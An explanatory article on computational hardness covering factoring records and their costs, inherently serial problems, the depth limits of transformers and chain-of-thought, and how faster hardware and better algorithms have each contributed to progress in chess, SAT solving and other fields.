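Chess and Go are exponential-time complete, meaning that they belong to the exponential-time class and a program can convert any other problem in the class into a position on the board. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein used such a conversion to show that chess requires exponential time. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the Japanese rule on repeated captures.

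Both theorems concern boards of any size, with more pieces or stones on larger boards. Ordinary chess has a fixed 8×8 board and about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so in principle a finite table could list the right move for each position. Looking up a move would take a fixed amount of time, no matter how quickly the difficulty grows on larger boards. Nobody could build the table because there are too many positions, but this limit has nothing to do with the theorem. Go on a 19×19 board has even more legal positions, about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰.

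Robson proved in 1984 that checkers, generalized to boards of any size, is also exponential-time complete. But in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved the 8×8 game, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They needed to examine only around 10¹⁴ of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

The theorems also concern perfect play. A program can beat every human at chess or Go by making fewer serious mistakes, without calculating how most positions would end under perfect play.

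### Problems that are hard on typical instances

Some problems stay hard even on random instances. One example is finding the largest group of mutual strangers in a network where each pair of people has an even chance of being friends. A simple method considers people one by one and adds each person who has no friends in the group so far. Once the group has k people, the next person qualifies with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the group stops growing at about log₂ n people in a network of n, or about 20 in a network of a million. In very large networks, the largest group of strangers is about twice that size. Richard Karp asked in 1976 whether a fast method could do even slightly better than log₂ n, and Dhawan and colleagues say researchers widely believe that none can.

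Cryptographers need problems whose typical instances are hard, because a cipher is useless if an attacker can read most messages. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a cipher on the NP-hard problem of picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke it in 1982 by exploiting a hidden structure in the lists used as keys.

RSA, a cipher from 1977, instead relies on the difficulty of factoring. To make a key, a computer picks two large primes at random and multiplies them. This choice matters because the product has no small factors, whereas about 77% of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Factoring is probably not NP-hard. A number's prime factors give a short proof of either a yes or a no answer to questions about its factors, and theorists don't expect any NP-hard problem to have short proofs of both.

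### How factoring works and how its cost grows

Factoring a 260-digit number by trying every prime in turn could take around 10¹²⁷ divisions. Faster methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number N. For example, when N is 1,649, the squares of 41 and 43 leave remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and N must divide their difference, which equals 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

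The remainders 32 and 200 were useful because their only prime factors are 2 and 5, which makes it easy to find a combination that multiplies to a square. For a large N, a computer collects billions of such numbers, a stage known as sieving, and then solves a huge set of linear equations to find the right combination. The number field sieve, the best known method for large N on ordinary computers, arranges the search so that the numbers it tests are smaller. Smaller numbers are more likely to have only small prime factors. Its running time is roughly

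exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The computation required grows faster than any polynomial in the length of N but more slowly than an exponential. At the size of current records, 1% more computation allows a number only about 0.04% longer, so a tenfold increase adds about 25 digits to a 260-digit number.

### The latest factoring records

In 1991, a company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of numbers as a factoring challenge. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the 250-digit number, RSA-250, was factored in 2020 after about 2,700 core-years, 2,450 of them spent on sieving. A core-year is a year of work by a single processor core. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team that factored it, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation.

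Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the work took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, over roughly two weeks. The sieving produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, which were used to build a final set of equations with about 656 million rows. Lu used the existing number field sieve, which AI coding agents helped adapt to graphics chips, and cut the cost of sieving about tenfold. If Thomé's estimate is right, each graphics chip did the work of about 600 of the processor cores used in 2020.

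Later that month Steve Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which is named for its length in bits, not digits. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports that Weis had help from Claude and used up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips. For comparison, one such chip can factor a 100-digit number in under a minute with Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, which uses an older sieve.

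| Number | Bits | Computing used or estimated | Work relative to RSA-260, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 2,700 core-years | 0.4 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 4,900 GPU-days | 1 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | Up to 2,048 graphics chips at once | 2.6 |
| 1,024-bit key | 1,024 | 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years (estimate) | 80 |
| 2,048-bit key | 2,048 | Far beyond any existing computer | 90 billion |

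The estimate for a 1,024-bit key comes from Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). It agrees with the formula, which scales RSA-250's computing time up to about 540,000 core-years. For the 2,048-bit keys now in common use, Cook's *New RSA number factored* gives a lower ratio of about 10 billion. Even with that ratio, factoring one key would cost about $4,000 trillion based on RSA-260's price, more than thirty times the world's yearly economic output.

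Breaking a cipher may be easier than solving the mathematical problem it is based on. Xakep describes a 2026 attack that forges signatures for a 1,024-bit RSA key without factoring it. The attack takes about 1,380 core-years of computing, and the attacker first needs temporary access to a service that applies the secret key to any number sent to it. Standard signature schemes add formatting that prevents this, so the attack threatens only certain systems.

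### Better growth rates at real key sizes

A better growth rate may make no practical difference at the input sizes people use. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* considers a hypothetical factoring method that takes n¹⁰ steps for an n-bit number. A 2,048-bit key would need about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, or 41 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. That is about 2¹¹⁰ steps, only four times fewer than the 2¹¹² that Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives as the usual estimate for factoring. Proving that factoring is in P would therefore be a historic result, but it would not necessarily make any RSA key breakable in practice.

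In November 2026 Google's Cogentic, a system of AI agents, improved the proven bound on factoring time for the first time since 1992. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), the number field sieve's growth rate had been derived using unproved assumptions, and Cogentic proved a bound with the same cube root in the exponent. But the constant in front of the cube root is over 100, compared with 1.92 in the formula above. If smaller terms are ignored, the new bound is lower than the 1992 bound only for numbers at least tens of trillions of bits long.

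Anthropic published a similar result on 30 November, an attack on some forms of lattice-based encryption, which hides data in high-dimensional grids. The attack would run on a quantum computer, which uses quantum states to explore many possibilities together. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Anthropic found that the attack is much slower than existing ones at the key sizes in use.

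A quantum computer, however, would change how quickly factoring time grows at practical sizes. Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) describes Peter Shor's 1994 method, which factors numbers in polynomial time on such a machine. Existing quantum computers are far too small to break real keys this way.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard on ordinary computers. In early December 2026, US security agencies and leading technology companies urged everyone to move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi links the warnings to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, but he judges that no system in use had been "cracked".

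### Which instances, what accuracy and what size

Staff scheduling is NP-hard, but a computer may still be able to plan a hospital's shifts for next month. The program only has to handle the schedules that the hospital needs. Next month's schedule will probably resemble last month's, with the same wards and contracts, so past schedules are a fair test of a program. The schedule may not have to be optimal, since one within 1% of the lowest overtime bill may be acceptable. The size is also fixed at perhaps 40 nurses and 28 days, so it doesn't matter how the running time would grow for 4,000 nurses.

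The same questions have much less encouraging answers for someone trying to break an RSA key. The key's owner generates a new instance from a distribution chosen to be hard. A number close to one of the prime factors is usually useless unless it is close enough for a special method to find the factor. The owner also chooses the key's length, and doubling it takes modest extra computation but multiplies the attacker's work by a billion or more.

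## Problems that more processors cannot speed up

The people who set the latest factoring records used hundreds or thousands of graphics chips at once, because most of the effort goes into sieving, where each chip can search its own range of numbers without waiting for the others. The next stage is harder to share out because the program solves the final equations by repeatedly multiplying a huge table by a list of numbers, and each multiplication starts from the result of the one before.

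### Work and depth

The work of a computation is its total number of steps. Its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, which is the work. With enough processors, a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds, so the depth is 20. With p processors, a computation takes at least as many rounds as its depth, and at least as many as its work divided by p.

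In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described what this means for a program that is only partly parallel. If a share s of the work is serial and the rest splits perfectly among p processors, the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor and 5% of it is serial. With 19 processors, the other 95 hours of work take 5 hours, so the whole job takes 10. With 950 processors, it takes 5.1 hours. The serial part still takes 5 hours however many processors are added, so the speed-up never exceeds 20-fold. Doubling the speed of every processor would halve the total time, however many there were.

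John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually run larger jobs, in which the serial share is often smaller. In weather forecasting, for example, a finer grid has more points, which extra processors can update at the same time. But a finer grid also needs more time steps, which have to run one after another, so a forecast on a grid twice as fine takes twice as long even with eight times as many processors.

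"More computation" can mean more chips or faster chips, and only faster chips speed up some tasks. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that required squaring a number about 80 trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed 2,048-bit number. Nobody knows how to skip squarings or divide them among computers without that number's prime factors, so a thousand ordinary computers would have finished little sooner than one. Rivest expected the puzzle to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running one core of an ordinary processor for about three and a half years. A rival team with a chip configured for this one calculation needed about two months.

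### Inherently serial problems

Complexity theorists describe parallel computing with circuits, which are layers of simple logic gates. All the gates in a layer work at the same time, so the number of layers represents time and the number of gates represents hardware. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit can solve it with a number of gates polynomial in the input length n and a number of layers that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20, so such a circuit might have 20 layers, or 400 if the power is two. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls every other problem inherently serial. Its definition uses threshold circuits, which include gates that output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, because these circuits closely match what a neural network can compute.

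P-complete problems are the best candidates for inherently serial problems. A P-complete problem is in P, and a highly parallel program can convert every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for all of P. The standard example is circuit evaluation, the problem of finding a circuit's output from its inputs and the wiring diagram of its n gates. A computer can do this in about n steps by working through the gates in order. But in a deep circuit each gate may depend on the one before, and nobody knows a general way to avoid working through them in sequence.

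Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, has the same difficulty. It is a row of black and white cells that all change at once. A cell is black in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all black. Predicting one cell 1,000 rows later by applying this rule means filling in about a million cells. With 2,000 processors, a computer can fill in a whole row at once and finish in 1,000 rounds, but nobody knows how to finish in far fewer. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that this prediction task is P-complete. An inherently serial problem can therefore gain a lot from its first few thousand processors and almost nothing from the next million.

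A small change to the rule allows a shortcut. Suppose a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Then, 1,024 rows later, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black in the first row. The computer can therefore work out the later row directly from the first, without computing the rows in between.

Nobody has proved that any problem in P is inherently serial. Even the much weaker claim that some problem in P lies outside the class TC⁰ is still open, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. TC⁰ consists of the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input grows.

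### How deep a transformer is

Essentially all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list, and a small neural network then processes the result. All the tokens in a prompt go through a layer at the same time, so a 96-layer model takes 96 stages whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

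Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, because a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can imitate the pass. The proofs assume that the number of digits the transformer stores for each value grows no faster than log n, where n is the length of the input. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, no such transformer can evaluate circuits of every size in one pass. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a transformer stays within TC⁰ even when a polynomial number of blank tokens is added to its input to let it do more computation in parallel. Running the same layers repeatedly does expand the range of problems it can solve.

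The limit applies to a fixed model given ever larger inputs, so it does not show that a particular model fails at a particular size. Adding a few layers may also be enough to overcome it. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer can tell whether two points in a network are connected if its number of layers grows as log n. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved one lower bound in 2024 that needs no unproved assumption, but it does not apply to real prompts. Kurtulush's *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) calculates that for a 28-layer model, the bound applies only to prompts of more than 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens.

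### How written steps add depth

A transformer gains depth when it writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because each token it writes becomes part of its input and the next token can depend on it. Liu and colleagues compare training with writing for a 96-layer model and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, the whole text is available in advance, so the model processes it in 96 stages. Writing the same text one token at a time takes 96 stages per token, or 3,145,728 in total.

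Kolaitis and Sengupta show how these steps expand the set of problems a transformer can solve. If the number of written tokens grows only as log n, the model stays within TC⁰. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P. In the proof, the transformer imitates a simple computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one move and one written symbol. To read the tape, the model adds up all the past moves to get its current position, uses attention to find its last visit there, and looks up the symbol it wrote.

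Transformers can solve more problems as their chains of thought get longer. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that raising the permitted number of steps from n² to n^2.02, for example, lets transformers solve additional problems. Earlier results implied this only for much larger increases, such as from n to n⁹. Unlike the limit on a single pass, the theorem does not depend on an unproved assumption. But a longer chain increases work as well as depth, and the theorem does not show which of the two accounts for the gain.

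Kurtulush's own experiment has the same ambiguity. On two sets of mathematics problems, three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were allowed either a short answer of at most 32 or 64 tokens, or up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, it added less than five points. These results fit the idea that mathematics needs depth, but the models also did far more total computation when they reasoned, and may have seen some of the knowledge questions during training.

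### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue for the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that progress on many important tasks requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. Their examples are cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions. Billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other can in principle carry out any computation, so predicting exactly where they end up is as hard to parallelize as running an arbitrary program. A school word problem resembles a small circuit whose gates add and multiply.

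The comparison with circuits is weakest for school mathematics. Kurtulush notes that the word problems in GSM8K, a standard test set, take only two to eight steps. A complexity class defined by how circuit depth grows with input size is of little use for analysing problems that short.

Liu and colleagues' main new theorem concerns diffusion models, which generate images, video and sometimes text by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They prove that, if a single step is within TC⁰, the whole process can still solve only problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many steps, because the steps soon stop changing the result. The error from using T steps falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, so a fixed number of steps comes close to the outcome of an infinite number. Each step has a fixed number of layers, so the total depth needed is also fixed, however many steps the model takes.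 In an earlier experiment that they cite, a diffusion model for text predicted language about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

The theorem assumes that the model has learned to remove noise accurately and that the complexity of its output does not grow with the problem. Therefore, it may not cover a diffusion model that writes out a long proof.

Liu and colleagues also list limits to the hypothesis as a whole. It assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial. Its theorems cover the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most instances that arise in practice, or approximate the answer well enough. The hypothesis also has little bearing on problems harder than those in P, where the total work is the main obstacle. A search through 2ⁿ combinations is easy to divide among processors, so more chips help as much as faster ones, but neither helps much.

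### One long chain or many short ones

An experiment that separates depth from work has to hold the total computation steady and change how much of it runs in sequence. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) used mazes to do this. The researchers gave a model a list of links in a network, a starting point and two destinations, and asked which destination was connected to the starting point. The routes included forks, detours and dead ends.

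Mirtaheri and colleagues trained a small transformer on the shortest routes through five-stage mazes, and it almost never found a valid route. It could not compute far enough ahead to choose correctly at the forks, and the chance of guessing correctly at all of them was about 1 in 768. A model trained on complete searches, with wrong turns and backtracking, always succeeded but wrote longer chains of reasoning. When the researchers cut these chains short and sampled many of them, a longer chain did better than several shorter ones at every total number of tokens. With three larger language models, voting among several chains helped only once each chain was about a thousand tokens long. Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their conclusion to this task, and add that extra chains become a better use of tokens once each chain is long enough.

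Finding a connection is not inherently serial, though. Suppose every point keeps a list of the points it can reach and, in each round, adds the lists kept by those points. The distance covered doubles each round, so ten rounds are enough for a route of 1,000 links. The short chains did badly because they never shared their results, and processors that communicate would not have this problem.

Splitting the computation often helps on harder and more varied tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, using six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The total budget was between 5 and 30 million tokens per task.

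| Test | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

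The scoring behind these figures favours splitting, because a task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts is right. Even so, the gain was small on mathematics and programming, where an attempt needs many tokens before it makes progress. The gain was also smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one, though this comparison used only 12 problems.

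In practice, making several attempts also requires picking the right one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five cheaper models each write three programs for each of 100 tasks. Choosing the program that passed the most published examples gave 453 correct answers out of 500. Letting each model judge its own programs gave only 376, mostly because the models often failed to return a usable choice.

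The results also depend on whether the extra serial steps are useful. When Sinha and colleagues had a model keep a running total, a vote among many direct answers was far less accurate than a chain of thought with the same number of tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite for artificially lengthened chains. With 16,000 tokens, several separate chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the model had to continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

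Researchers have also compared depth and width inside the network. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated humanoid robot in which a network with eight narrow layers outperformed one with four layers that were 16 times as wide. But *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) found that a 64-layer language model predicted text worse than a 32-layer model of similar size. It estimates that ten times as much training compute calls for about 1.3 times as many layers, each about 2.2 times as wide. Deeper networks can represent longer computations, but they are harder to train. *LoopFold* (2026) keeps the number of sequential stages fixed and adds parallel computation to each. Each increase in width improved text prediction, but by less than the one before.

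### What this means for AI hardware

Processor clock rates have risen little since the mid-2000s. Most of the growth in AI computing has come from more arithmetic units on each chip and more chips in each data centre. Transformers suit this hardware better than the recurrent networks they replaced, which update an internal state one token at a time and so cannot process a whole text at once in training. However, transformers perform fewer computations in sequence as they read a text. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, tested both kinds of network on computer programs in which each instruction could cause later ones to be skipped. A single-layer recurrent network stayed accurate on much longer programs than transformers did.

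A transformer loses much of its parallel advantage when it generates text. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calculates that, even with unlimited processors, the token-by-token steps dominate the depth, which is the longest sequence of operations that must run one after another. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. Ten times as many chips could answer ten times as many questions in that time, but each answer would arrive little sooner. Splitting the arithmetic for one token across more chips helps only until the time spent exchanging results cancels the gain.

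The speed of a single chain often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. To write one token, a chip has to read all the parameters the model uses. If these take up 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 5 terabytes a second, each token takes at least 20 milliseconds. Reading the parameters once can serve hundreds of users together, so it is much easier to produce more answers than to produce each one faster. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend investing in processors with high clock rates and less data movement, such as very large chips that keep their memory next to the arithmetic units. Speculative decoding, a software method, often makes writing two or three times faster by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass.

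Training is also partly serial, because each adjustment to the model's parameters starts from the result of the last. A developer who trains on 10 trillion tokens and adjusts the parameters after every 10 million makes a million adjustments, which take almost 12 days at one second each. More chips allow the developer to use more tokens per adjustment, but beyond a certain point this barely reduces the number of adjustments needed.

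## Faster hardware compared with better algorithms

A developer who cannot buy a faster chip may still find a better algorithm. Hardware and algorithms have improved together since the 1950s, often through the work of the same people, so the historical record rarely shows how much each contributed. For example, a chess program from 2020 beats one from 1990 partly because it runs on a faster machine and partly because it chooses better which moves to examine.

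### Computing power in five fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* attributes half or more of the progress in five fields to computing power. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso reached that estimate by plotting performance in each field against the logarithm of computing power and fitting a straight line. The slope is the performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

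The study had to measure computing power differently in each field. For chess, it counted the positions a program examines per second, using programs from 1957 to 2019. For Go, it used floating-point operations per second, starting in 1990 because earlier records are scarce. For weather, it used the total capacity of the US weather agency's computers, not the part that a single forecast uses. For oil, it compared the power of BP's supercomputers with the success of the company's exploratory offshore wells, after dropping three other companies whose data were too thin or looked unreliable. Protein folding was the hardest case, because only five of about 200 papers from a regular prediction contest gave enough information to estimate the computing used.

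| Field | Measure of performance | Gain with ten times the computing power | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33 °F less | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the true shape, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | Share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

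The last column would be 100% if every point lay exactly on the line. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, it ranges from 92% down to 73%.

The returns to computing power look small when expressed as elasticities. A 1% increase in computing power was associated with a 0.02% to 0.04% smaller weather error and a 0.11% higher drilling success rate, so large gains needed enormous growth in computing. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while the agency's computing power grew roughly a hundred-million-fold.

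### Two trends that rise together

A close fit does not show that computing power caused the improvement. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year, while their computing power grew tenfold about every seven years. Dividing one trend by the other gives about 270 points per tenfold increase, close to the fitted 242. The result would be the same even if most of the gain had come from better methods. Anything else that grew steadily over those decades, such as programmers' knowledge of how to search, would also have fitted well. The chess measure also mixes hardware with methods, because either a faster processor or more efficient code lets a program examine more positions per second.

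Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields had already tested the causal link by experiment. The weather agency, for example, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. IBM's engineers expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed when they planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Owners also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, which they probably wouldn't have done if the machines hadn't helped. These are good reasons to believe that computing power improves results, but they don't show how much of the past improvement it produced.

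A stricter test compares changes instead of levels. If computing power drives performance, a program that uses much more of it than its predecessor should also show an unusually large improvement. In Go, this test gave 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power, close to the original 246. In chess, the estimate fell to 93 points with a standard error of 55, so the effect could be close to zero. The estimate for oil halved, and for weather a clear effect remained only in three-day forecasts. The test may be too strict, though, because it counts only immediate gains and programmers can take years to exploit a new machine.

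In one case from the paper's appendix, Rosetta@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers, kept the same method but calculated more candidate shapes for each protein. For the hardest proteins, the appendix table gives a gain of 0.3 points out of 100 for ten times more computation, while the text gives 3%. Both figures are less than half of the 6.7 points found across different programs. The rest probably came from new methods introduced alongside the extra computing power. Two of the five data points are versions of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes in a new way, yet in the fitted line, the whole difference counts as an effect of computing power.

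### Old and new SAT programs on old and new machines

Running old and new programs on both old and new machines separates the effect of hardware from that of software. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for satisfiability, which is NP-complete but often easy in practice. They ran three programs from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a PC from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

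| Program | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the old programs | 53 | 80 |
| Average of the new programs | 94 | 191 |

New programs on the old machine solved slightly more problems on average than old programs on the new machine. Both combinations solved 124 problems if a problem counts as solved when at least one program in the group solved it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

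The averages also show why neither the new machine nor the new programs have a fixed share of the credit. Starting from 53 problems, the machine alone adds 27 and the programs alone add 41, but together they add 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The machine therefore accounts for 27 of the added problems if it is introduced first and 97 if it is introduced second, while the programs account for 111 or 41 respectively.

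One reason for this interaction is that programmers design software for the machines they have. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, was the best program on the new machine but solved fewer problems on the old one than either of the other new programs. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its data structures and settings suit modern hardware. Grasp, by contrast, solved only three more problems after twenty years of hardware progress, as one would expect if its running time grew exponentially on the problems it had failed to solve.

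Some choices in the experiment favoured one side of the comparison. Researchers had often used this collection of problems to tune their programs, which may have helped the newer programs. Every program ran on a single core with at most 512 megabytes of memory, so the 2019 machine could not use all its advantages. Fichte and colleagues also left out collections with very large recent problems, because the old machine could not have held them.

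### Chess programs across three decades of hardware

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) proposes an experiment to measure this interaction in chess. Progress could come from bigger computers, better software, or software better adapted to bigger computers. The experimenter would first run an old program on an old machine and find how little computation a new program needs to match it. The next step would be to run the new program on a new machine and find how much computation the old program needs to match it. If the new program needs a hundredth of the computation in the first test, and the old program needs 10,000 times as much in the second, then better software accounts for a factor of 100 on the old machine, and adaptation to bigger computers accounts for another factor of 100.

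Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured how a modern program performs with less and less computation. Stockfish 8, released in 2016, played against copies of itself that had half as much computation, and Hippke repeated this for twelve halvings in all. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 Elo points and the last by 335, so ten times more computation adds about 70 points at the top of the range and about 840 at the bottom. The historical estimate of 242 is therefore an average over many programs at different points on curves like this one, not a fixed property of chess. The individual steps are noisy, and matches between copies of one program tend to exaggerate differences in rating.

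On this curve, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's 1997 rating when it examines about 86,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions every second. Hippke estimates that a good home computer from 1997 could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level, whereas PCs running the chess programs of their own day did not reach that level until about 2006. In an earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke estimated that a computer from 1994 would have been enough, but the later estimate uses measured speeds for chess programs on old processors. Hippke also found in the earlier post that neural-network chess programs lose more strength on slow machines than conventional programs do.

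Part of what looks like better software may come from computation done during development. Christiano notes that developers used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in modern programs, for example by having them play huge numbers of games or by working out endings exhaustively. A programmer in 1997 would not have had enough computing power to do that work, even with today's ideas.

The opposite swap, running an old program on a new machine, brings a smaller gain. On a PC of its time, Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s, was 1,215 points weaker than Stockfish 13 on a modern PC. Running Rebel 6 on a modern machine with about 200 times the computing power closed only about 274 points of that gap, give or take 60.

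Hardware explains more of the progress over shorter periods. Stockfish 3 (2013) needed about 32 times as much computation to equal Stockfish 13 (2021). Over those eight years, processors in a similar price range became about eight times faster. In the reverse test, Stockfish 13 equalled Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of the computation. The factors from the two tests are so similar that adaptation to bigger computers seems to have mattered little between the two versions, though the reverse test had only ten games.

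### Progress in six kinds of algorithm

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) surveyed satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, planning problems and machine learning. Grace concluded that better algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware.

The rates behind that average differ greatly. In SAT competitions, where every program runs on the same hardware, performance rose by 5% to 15% a year. Programs for mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed each year. By 2004, for one type of planning problem without the whole-number condition, algorithms had produced a 3,300-fold speed-up and hardware a 1,600-fold speed-up. Factoring records rose by about 5.5 digits a year, but Grace could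 not separate the causes because people were also using far more computing time on each record.

Fast progress attracts attention, so a survey like this may overstate the usual rate. The most striking figures are for simulations of magnetic materials, which hardware made about a thousand times faster between 1970 and 1995, and algorithms made a further ten million times faster. But Grace took these figures from a report written to argue for more investment in simulation, whose writers had good reason to choose impressive examples.

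The even split between hardware and algorithms in chess is itself a rough estimate. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to faster machines just as Rybka 3, a much stronger program, appeared, and the top rating jumped. Other lists that kept their old hardware also showed a jump, so the faster machines cannot have been the only cause. Hardware's contribution is clearer in tests of individual Go programs, where a sixfold increase in speed added about 260 Elo points at mid-range levels and considerably less at higher ones.

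Grace also found that new algorithms tended to help more with slow problems than with fast ones. For some kinds of random SAT problem, programs in a later competition took longer on instances that had needed less than a second, but only about an eighth as long on those that had needed more than 100 seconds. This pattern appeared when Grace compared the easier instances of each kind, but not when Grace compared the harder ones.

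### Why a better growth rate can outdo any machine

The speedup from an algorithm with a lower growth rate increases with instance size, whereas the speedup from a faster machine stays the same. For example, replacing a sorting method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log₂ n divides the number of steps by n / log₂ n, which is 100 for a thousand records, 50,000 for a million and 33 million for a billion. On a machine 1,000 times faster, the old method is faster than the new method on the original machine only up to about 13,700 records. An even faster machine would raise that limit, but the new method on the slower machine would still be faster for all sufficiently large inputs.

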